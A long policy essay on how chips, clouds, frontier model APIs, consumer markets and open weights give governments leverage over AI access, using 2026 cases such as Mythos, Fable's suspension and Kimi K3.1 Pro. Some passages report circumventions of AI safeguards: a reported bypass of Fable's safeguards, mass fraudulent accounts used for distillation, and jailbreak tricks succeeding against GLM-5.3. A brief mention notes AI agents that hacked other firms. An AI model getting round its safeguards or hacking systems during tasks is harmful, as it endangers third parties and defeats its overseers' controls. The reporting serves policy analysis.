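A foreign bank that sends payments through New York must know whom it is paying for, and a foreign data centre with American chips now has a similar duty. A breach would be harder to detect, though, because a dollar payment passes through a New York bank, while no American company stands between the Spanish data centre and its Chinese tenant. Outsiders have to estimate who uses the world's AI chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does for five leading developers. Investigators would probably need a whistleblower, a careless customer or access to the operator's records, and a front company like Megaspeed makes all of these harder to use.

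The maximum fines could be comparable. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the fine for an illegal $5 billion chip order could exceed the $8.9 billion BNP Paribas paid. Wilful violations can also carry up to 20 years in prison. But actual penalties, such as Seagate's, have been far smaller, so operators have had little reason to expect anything close to the maximum.

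Banks fear losing their dollar accounts even more than they fear fines. The nearest equivalent for a data centre is losing its supply of new chips, which BIS can cut off by putting it on the Entity List or temporarily banning exports to it. Unlike ABLV, a blacklisted data centre could keep renting out its existing chips for years, including to the Chinese tenant, although lenders might abandon it sooner. The Chinese tenant depends on the data centre much as the Accra bank depends on New York, but Washington has no more power over a foreign data centre than over any other buyer of chips.

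American-owned clouds are more exposed because the US government can regulate them through their head offices. When the Treasury puts a foreigner under full financial sanctions, American companies may no longer provide that person with any services, including cloud services. The Entity List is weaker here because it restricts goods and technology but does not generally prohibit renting out computing power.

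Only part of Egan and Heim's proposal has become law. The November rule includes a threshold, ownership checks and a power to refuse service above that threshold. Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made customer checks a condition for some chip sales to China. The Federal Register text requires the company that receives the chips to have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

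American providers still have no general duty under these rules to identify every large customer and report the risky ones. The November rule also appears to leave out much computing inside the United States, because it applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. Renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company may involve neither. IST describes the Remote Access Security Act as an attempt to control this kind of access. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, tells companies to expect customer verification and records of individual transactions.

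The rule also restricts companies by where they have their headquarters, regardless of how carefully they develop AI. It therefore serves to deny Chinese companies access, which they cannot regain by testing their models for dangerous abilities or admitting inspectors. BIS officials decide licences case by case and could attach safety conditions, though nothing in the rule's stated purpose suggests that they intend to. A licence to serve a tenant is easier to enforce over time than a licence to ship a chip.

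### Other places to run the work

Chinese cloud providers already offer an alternative to American ones for ordinary computing. A ministry that fears losing access to American clouds could keep its websites and tax records with Alibaba or Huawei, though it would have to spend some money and retrain staff. Renting a large AI cluster from a Chinese provider would be harder, because Chinese companies are themselves short of advanced chips and many want to rent American chips outside China.

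An organisation can also avoid cloud providers by running its own servers. In 2025 companies ran about 36 percent of their computing workloads in the cloud and the same share in their own buildings, according to an Omdia analyst cited in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Most of that work runs on ordinary servers that are easy to buy. But running AI outside the cloud means buying advanced chips, which are subject to the American chip controls.

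The effect of restricting cloud access therefore depends on restricting chips. If foreign buyers could get advanced chips freely, they could build their own data centres or rent from providers outside American control, and a ban on cloud access would mainly inconvenience them. If the United States restricted chips but allowed remote access, as it largely did until November 2026, its targets could still use the restricted chips by renting them.

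### The International Criminal Court and Europe's sovereign clouds

Cutting off one customer can also drive away others. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians concluded that the United States could cut off an international court's digital services.

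Microsoft gave a narrower account, saying that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it never suspended services to the court itself. On this account, the case is evidence that a sanctioned person can lose a cloud service, but not that a whole institution can. The statement doesn't make clear whether Microsoft or the court's staff disconnected the account.

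The sanctions did not get Washington what it wanted either, at least at first. In July 2025 the court's judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrant. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. Office software is much easier to replace than a large AI cluster, so the court's planned switch is better evidence of lost trust than of how quickly AI customers could leave.

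In April 2025 Microsoft, seeing a danger to its European business, promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. Banks have responded to American pressure by dropping customers, but those customers are mostly small, whereas Microsoft earns a large part of its revenue in Europe. In a dispute with a rich region, cloud companies may therefore try to limit the American government's leverage rather than add to it as banks have.

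European governments also want "sovereign clouds", which are meant to keep working if a foreign government objects. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for such services, worth up to €180 million over six years, and graded bidders partly on their exposure to foreign laws and suppliers. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, run by local companies with staff in the EU. Amazon still owns it, and nobody has tested what would happen if Washington ordered the parent company to do something European law forbids.

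Thales controls S3NS, a French venture that offers Google's cloud software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's. An American order to disconnect a customer would not bind these French owners directly, but if the United States ordered Google and Microsoft to stop supplying updates, the software would gradually become unsafe to use. OVHcloud and Scaleway, two other French companies, rely less on American software.

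In July 2025 Synergy estimated that European companies held about 15 percent of the European cloud market. If American companies supply the rest, doubling the European share to 30 percent would reduce American leverage by 37 percent in the full version of Clayton and colleagues' formula, whatever the elasticity.

European clouds would help less with AI computing than with ordinary cloud services, because their AI data centres also use American chips. Section 744.24 applies to those chips whoever owns the data centre. A cloud company in Paris could refuse to drop a Chinese customer, but it would then have to buy its next processors elsewhere.

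## Frontier model APIs

Ghana's ministries could also pay an American developer for answers from its model instead of buying or renting chips. A translation office in Accra, for example, would send each document through the developer's API. If the developer closed the account, the office would keep its existing translations but could not make new ones.

As with dollar clearing, the office needs the provider again for every document. The provider also receives the text of every request. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company kept data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

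The simplest way for a provider to shut customers out is to serve only those in listed countries. OpenAI's list covered 188 countries and regions in 2024, but not China, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. Users can evade a country block by routing their connection through another country or buying from a reseller, so some providers also check who their customers are and who owns them. Providers can close the account of anyone who gets past these controls. They can also reserve their most dangerous model for organisations they have vetted and sell everyone else a safer one.

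### Two bans on Chinese customers

OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government blocked it, but Chinese developers could still reach OpenAI's models through the API. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would block this access on 9 July. The block also affected other countries without official service, such as Russia, Iran and Venezuela, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that OpenAI gave no specific reason and that no government had forced it to act.

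Chinese competitors immediately tried to win these customers. According to Caixin Global (2024), Zhipu AI and Alibaba made offers on 25 June, and nearly ten other developers soon did the same. China Daily's *US firm's AI tech ban set to inspire homegrown innovation* reports that Alibaba gave away 22 million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill customers. Moonshot's API accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so developers could switch to it by changing only a few settings.

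The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that OpenAI's cutoff would do most companies little harm, because they could use domestic models or buy access to OpenAI's through Microsoft. State media had an interest in playing down the loss, but Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* also predicted a limited effect, mainly because Chinese websites that offered large models already had to register them and get official approval.

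Anthropic's terms also excluded China, but Chinese companies were buying access through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. The US Treasury uses a similar ownership test for sanctions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives as one reason that Chinese law can force Chinese companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

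The excluded companies did not necessarily lose access to other American models. Two months later, ByteDance's coding tool, Trae, dropped Anthropic's Claude models for users outside China but kept models from OpenAI and Google. A single developer does not have enough of the market to create a chokepoint.

Both bans were denial. Neither company asked the Chinese government for anything, so Beijing had no policy it could change to get access back.

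### Who got Mythos, and on what terms

Claude Mythos Preview was much harder to replace. When Anthropic introduced it on 7 April 2026, the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave access to partners such as Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software first.

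Foreign banks and governments also wanted access to Mythos. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). At the end of May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had not yet worked out access (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In the meantime the White House had objected to Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies, because of security concerns and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

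Japan's three largest banks raised their request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo on 12 May. The American side indicated that it would view the request favourably, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A source told Reuters that the banks would have the model within about two weeks. The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) reported that Japan's finance minister met Bessent the same day and then announced a public-private working group on the cybersecurity risks. The group was a response to Mythos, but nobody reported that Washington had made it a condition of access.

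The European Union waited longest for access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded it after learning that the model had found flaws in systems Europeans use every day, The Next Web reported. The European Commission warned that it would secure access "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the EU access to its own new model.

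After a meeting on 29 May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a sufficiently secure way to use it. This took all summer, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5, but not the newer version 5.1, in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

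The published terms for access to Mythos were about keeping the model secure. When Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries in June, it required each to meet its security standards, but it did not ask their governments to license AI developers or admit inspectors. There is no sign that any government changed its AI rules to get Mythos. The EU instead threatened to use its rules against Anthropic.

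Mythos still shows that a model can briefly become almost a chokepoint. Only one company had it, and central bankers badly wanted their banks to have access. A controller with a clear demand might have won a concession in April or May. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. FATF normally gives a country a year before naming it, so this kind of leverage could expire before a government had passed a law.

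### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Amazon had reportedly shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and the officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic refused and that the method could give attackers a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

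On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals off both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could read every request but could not reliably tell the sender's nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. A New York bank, by contrast, knows where its client is based. An order that named countries would have been easier to carry out, since Anthropic already blocked some countries.

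Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Users could lose and regain access to a hosted model about as quickly as a bank can lose and regain a dollar account.

If the order was coercion, its target was Anthropic. Foreign governments received no demand, so they could do nothing to restore access. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company agreed to let federal officials test new models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Washington used the threat to Anthropic's sales to change its conduct, which is roughly what American regulators do to banks.

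Foreigners lost little because Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models stayed available, but the order still alarmed them. In France, politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for Europe to have its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The United States got nothing from the affected countries in return, and any that respond by building or buying a substitute will be harder to threaten next time.

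### Who has the power to refuse

A company can turn away customers under its own terms of service without government approval. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, calls the firms that control chips, computing and leading models "digital warlords" because they decide who may use advanced AI and on what conditions. But Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to make Ghana's access depend on Ghana's AI laws, and if it tried, Ghana could buy from OpenAI. A government could make all the American developers refuse together if it had the legal authority.

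That authority is uncertain. Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such a letter might cover:

- The model's weights are clearly technology, but customers of an API never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking every foreign user.
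- Access to the running model is what the June order restricted, and it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is difficult to treat access to a model as an export. When the user is a foreigner inside the United States, Commerce has to show that the company "released" technology to that person. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and its long-standing position on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code.

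Commerce could reply that a determined user can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules still don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never settle the question.

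The Treasury's sanctions on named people are better established, and its sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services. Extending sanctions to everyone in a country's AI market would be harder, because the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

The November 2026 rule deleted the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, as Morrison Foerster explain. It added no power over hosted models. The US government therefore has clearer authority over the chips in a data centre than over the model running on them. Even if the Remote Access Security Act became law, BIS would probably have to put models back on its control list, or write to developers individually, before the law affected the translation office in Accra.

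### What a customer can keep

API customers can sometimes use distillation to gain a lasting ability from temporary access. They send the provider's stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model to give similar answers, which can be much cheaper than paying experts to write the answers. If the provider then closes their account, they still have the model they trained.

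A distilled model learns mainly what was covered by the questions put to the original model, so it is only a partial copy. Its developer also needs a good model to start from and enough computing power to train it. Distillation is therefore useful to China, which has both, but nearly irrelevant to a ministry that only wants its documents translated.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's terms already barred all three, but its checks failed to keep them out, although it could later count the exchanges from its records. It attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, which seems too few to explain much of what DeepSeek's models can do.

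DeepSeek had rejected a similar accusation from OpenAI the year before. It told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data could include AI-generated text. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, because developers rarely publish their training data.

### If every American API closed tomorrow

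If the US government had the legal power to cut Ghana off from every American API and used it, the customer service systems, coding tools and translation software that rely on them would stop working immediately. Programmers could soon connect most of these systems to a Chinese or French provider, or to an open model, the best of which are only months behind the leading closed ones. Checking the replacements would take longer because a new model makes different mistakes, and a hospital might need months before it trusted one.

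Clayton and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the cost of losing access to American model APIs. Suppose that Ghanaian firms spend 1 percent of their input budget on model APIs, buy 90 percent of that from American companies and have no domestic supplier. With an elasticity of 6, the firms would lose about 2 percent of their profits. With an elasticity of 1.78, similar to that of finance, they would lose about 11 percent.

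Chinese providers quickly courted OpenAI's customers in 2024, which suggests that the higher elasticity is more accurate for routine work. The lower one may be right for a bank that needs the best available model to find flaws in its software before attackers do. Potential losses will also grow as firms come to rely on AI. If Ghanaian firms spent 5 percent of their budget on APIs, they would lose about 9 percent of their profits even with the higher elasticity.

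At present, a cut-off would cause Ghana an expensive disruption and deny it the most capable models, but it would still have AI. Losing its dollar accounts would do much more harm. These figures understate the damage from cutting off the whole EU, because the remaining providers, especially the Chinese ones, don't have enough advanced chips to take on hundreds of millions of new users at once.

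## Large consumer markets

A country that has no chips, cloud companies or leading models to withhold may still have customers that foreign AI companies want. Its government can set conditions for selling to them, and each company decides whether to meet those conditions everywhere, meet them only in that country, or leave the market.

Suppose an American developer makes $2 billion a year in profit in the European Union. A new EU rule would cost it $300 million a year there, and running a separate European version of its product would cost another $100 million a year. Leaving would cost it the full $2 billion, so the company stays. If following the rule in the rest of the world would cost less than $100 million a year, it applies the rule everywhere to avoid running a separate version. The company would leave only if complying cost more than $2 billion a year, so the profit a company makes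 in a market limits what that market's government can demand.

### When one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". The clearest example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the GDPR's privacy policy to keep access to Europe, and the law influenced companies or governments in at least 120 countries.

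Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that satisfies the strictest rule usually satisfies the rest. They must also apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers meet this condition because few will move abroad to get a different chatbot, whereas a tax on deposits may send the money abroad. Finally, treating one market differently from the others must be impractical or expensive for a company.

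For AI, the EU meets three of these conditions fairly well. It has about 450 million residents, its AI Act covers models sold there wherever the developer trained them, and the United States has no comparable federal law on the most capable models. Its ability to enforce the Act is still unproven.

How easily companies can confine an EU rule to Europe depends on what the rule covers. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole world, so if the EU requires it to document the training or test for dangerous abilities, other countries benefit too. Rules about a finished product are much easier to confine to Europe, because the developer can switch a feature off country by country. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules on training and testing. This is hard to confirm, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety policies before the Act's duties applied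 to them.

### What the EU can demand of AI developers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control over the AI.

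On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. According to the European Commission, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safety measures, and tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

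A developer with €50 billion in annual sales could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If it made a fifth of those sales in the EU, an order to leave the market would cost it €10 billion in sales every year. The order is therefore the more serious threat, but it would also take the model away from European businesses that rely on it.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred recently, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Some of the incidents involved AI agents that had hacked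 other firms, and lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also warned that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. The procedure for fines was still a draft in October. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

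The EU has the power to fine AI developers but has not yet used it against one. Banks, by contrast, know what happened to BNP Paribas and ABLV, so they often comply without regulators having to act against them.

### The products Europe didn't get

In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple said the Commission's interpretation would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that EU law was "non-negotiable", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame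 each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

Europe as a whole provided nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales the year before, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. But Apple could withhold one feature without giving up those sales. It kept selling iPhones in Europe with the old Siri and offered Siri AI there on Macs, according to its announcement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*. The Commission had designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's.

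The missing feature also put pressure on the Commission, whose officials received hundreds of emails from consumers accusing Brussels of denying them the new technology, according to a Financial Times report cited by MacRumors (2026). A government that keeps a popular product out of its own market has to answer to its own voters, whereas most of the people who suffer when the United States cuts a foreign bank off from dollars live abroad.

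Apple may have had other reasons for the delay. The German technology blog mobiFlip, in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), suspects that Siri AI was unfinished and notes that the test version lacked many languages. That doesn't explain the delay in France, where the assistant already answered in French on Macs (Aymeric, *Siri AI*, 2026). By November Apple was describing its work with the EU as constructive, and mobiFlip guessed that the feature would arrive in spring 2027. The size of the European market may well bring Apple to an agreement, but Europeans will have waited months for the feature.

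A company can comply in Europe only, as Meta did with its AI assistant. Meta paused the assistant's European launch in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train AI on users' posts. In March 2025, Meta launched a more limited version in Europe, while Americans kept the full one.

### Tariffs in reply

A government that uses access to its market as leverage may also face American retaliation, including limits on chip exports. After the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April 2025, the White House called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion" (Brussels Signal, 2026). That August, President Trump threatened higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips for countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

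Calcara (2026) argues in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that unless Europe becomes more united, promises made to avoid American tariffs and export controls will continue to shape its AI policy. These promises include buying large volumes of American AI chips. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but European companies had also lobbied for one and the technical standards were late. The rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect American companies, took effect on time.

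### Certifying states instead of companies

The EU sets conditions for companies. Trager and colleagues want a coalition of markets to set them for governments, in these steps:

1. A group of states creates an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators and firms.
2. Each state regulates its own developers. It might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, for companies that use more than a set amount of computing power, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
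3. The IAIO checks whether the state has put the standards into law and can enforce them, then certifies the state or refuses. A state that can't afford its own inspectors can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.
4. Participating states allow imports and sales of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain has a certificate.
5. They may also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states, and agree not to undercut each other's refusals.
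6. In the strongest version, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate.

The 10²⁴ threshold, which the proposal offers only as an example, now looks low. DeepSeek's V3 exceeded it about threefold in 2024.

The IAIO would certify states rather than companies, partly to protect trade secrets. International inspectors inside the leading companies could learn things that rival governments want to know, so national regulators would inspect the companies instead. FATF similarly grades a country's supervision of its banks rather than inspecting the banks.

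The sixth step addresses a common weakness of international penalties, which is that each government wants others to bear the cost of punishing an offender, so often none does. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, they apply unless governments act together to stop them. However, the arrangement depends on its largest members, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow.

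The restrictions could arguably comply with world trade law, which allows measures to protect life, health and essential security. A state might still have to show that its ban helped to achieve its purpose and that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. An agreed international standard would make both points easier to argue. Retaliation is probably a greater obstacle than a lawsuit, as Europe has found with rules that apply only to companies.

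### Could a customs officer tell?

The proposal is modeled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country fails to meet the organization's standards. An airline can't hide which country it comes from, because its planes have to land at U.S. airports.

The use of AI is harder to detect. The Trager scheme would require "any AI involved in product development" to come from a certified jurisdiction. But if a Ghanaian company used a Chinese model to design chairs and exported them to Germany, customs officers could not tell by inspecting the chairs that the model had been used.

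If a car or phone contains AI software, officials could require the maker to declare which AI model it uses and could test a sample. But the maker can replace the software over the internet after the product has cleared customs. A contract or program written with AI may never go through customs.

Customs services have faced similar problems with goods whose origin is hard to see. The United States presumes that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, and laboratories can help by tracing cotton to the region where it grew. A government could likewise make importers prove which AI their suppliers used. But no laboratory test can reliably identify which AI model was used to design a chair, so importers would have to rely on paperwork.

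Trager and colleagues cite forestry as an example of how to trace goods that look identical, since auditors certify each company that handles the wood. They also point to techniques for marking digital files to show their origin. Both methods would help with honest suppliers, but a supplier with something to hide can leave the model out of its records or remove the mark. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products.

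A ban on selling uncertified models directly is much more practical. Regulators can find the company that offers a chatbot to the public, order app stores to remove the chatbot and warn businesses against buying it. A government could enforce that part of the scheme reasonably well, but the ban would threaten only countries that sell AI abroad.

### How much of the world a seller would lose

Even the United States takes only about 13 percent of world imports, which Fishman cites to show that its market is not a chokepoint. For a certification scheme to work like a chokepoint, its members would need to buy roughly nine-tenths of what the target sells.

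Goods imports are an imperfect guide to AI, because rich countries buy a larger share of expensive software and devices than of goods in general. Apple's European sales suggest that some companies would lose well over 13 percent of their sales, but even a company that lost 27 percent would keep almost three-quarters of them. AI companies that are short of computing capacity would also lose less than the sales figures suggest while the shortage lasted, because they could use the chips that had served their European customers to serve others.

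A coalition of the United States, the EU and other rich democracies would be far more threatening than any of them alone. But it would need the American government to support rules binding American companies, and for now Washington threatens tariffs over such rules. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections, hoping that a weakened Trump will make agreement more likely.

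### Companies want customers, but governments may not

A regulator's leverage over an AI company depends heavily on whether the company wants to sell in the regulator's market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

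In January 2025 the same authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing the data, though the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had less to lose than OpenAI, since it earned little in Italy and offered its chatbot for free. But a year later it still cared enough about Italy to promise the country's competition authority that it would warn users more clearly about false answers, and the competition authority closed a separate case.

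Neither order required anything of the American or Chinese government. A government that wants AI for its army, intelligence services or ministries has no foreign customers to lose. China's government has kept ChatGPT out of its own market, and a threat to keep Chinese chatbots out of Europe wouldn't stop it from training a model for military use. It might even welcome the computing power that its companies would no longer need to serve European users.

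Market access can still influence a government indirectly if companies that fear losing foreign sales press it to change the law. Banks did this in Thailand and the Philippines when FATF threatened their business. But companies can also ask their government to fight the foreign rule, and a powerful government may agree, as the US government did when it defended Apple and Meta.

Ghana couldn't credibly threaten Europe with tariffs, but it sells almost no AI there. Refusing a certificate would hurt Ghana's cocoa and gold exports only if European importers could find out which AI the exporters had used.

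## Open weights and the spread of capability

The translation office in Accra could also download a model and run it without anyone's permission. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who has copied the files can use the model without a Moonshot account, and nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch the copy off. A bank has no similar way to make dollar payments, because a New York bank has to agree to each one.

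A published model "cannot be recalled", according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and its users can remove the safeguards. Often they don't need to, because simple tricks can get past them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used such tricks on a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, and succeeded in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what other testers found with the model's previous version.

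A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore loses both of the powers that a New York bank has over a foreign bank. The developer can't see what people do with the model, and it has no practical way to make them meet conditions.

Running the model still takes hardware. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Each takes up half a byte to one byte, depending on how much the user compresses the model, so together they fill 1.5 to 3 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 19 to 38 of them, plus memory for the requests it is processing. Ghana's 1,000 chips could hold a few dozen copies, and each could serve many people at once.

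The translation office would probably choose a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. The office could also pay any company that hosts a large open model, and switch to another if that company stopped serving it.

### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models from different years on a common scale and measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

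Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so launch-day figures usually understate the lag for people who rely on open models.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI later tested Kimi on simulated computer networks. On three of them, Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, five months before Kimi's weights. Neither model completed the hardest network.

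Part of this gap is deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, likewise thinks closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai. An estimate of three months is therefore probably too low for much real work.

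All these comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released publicly. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least two months before it sold the public a comparable model.

### What a delay costs

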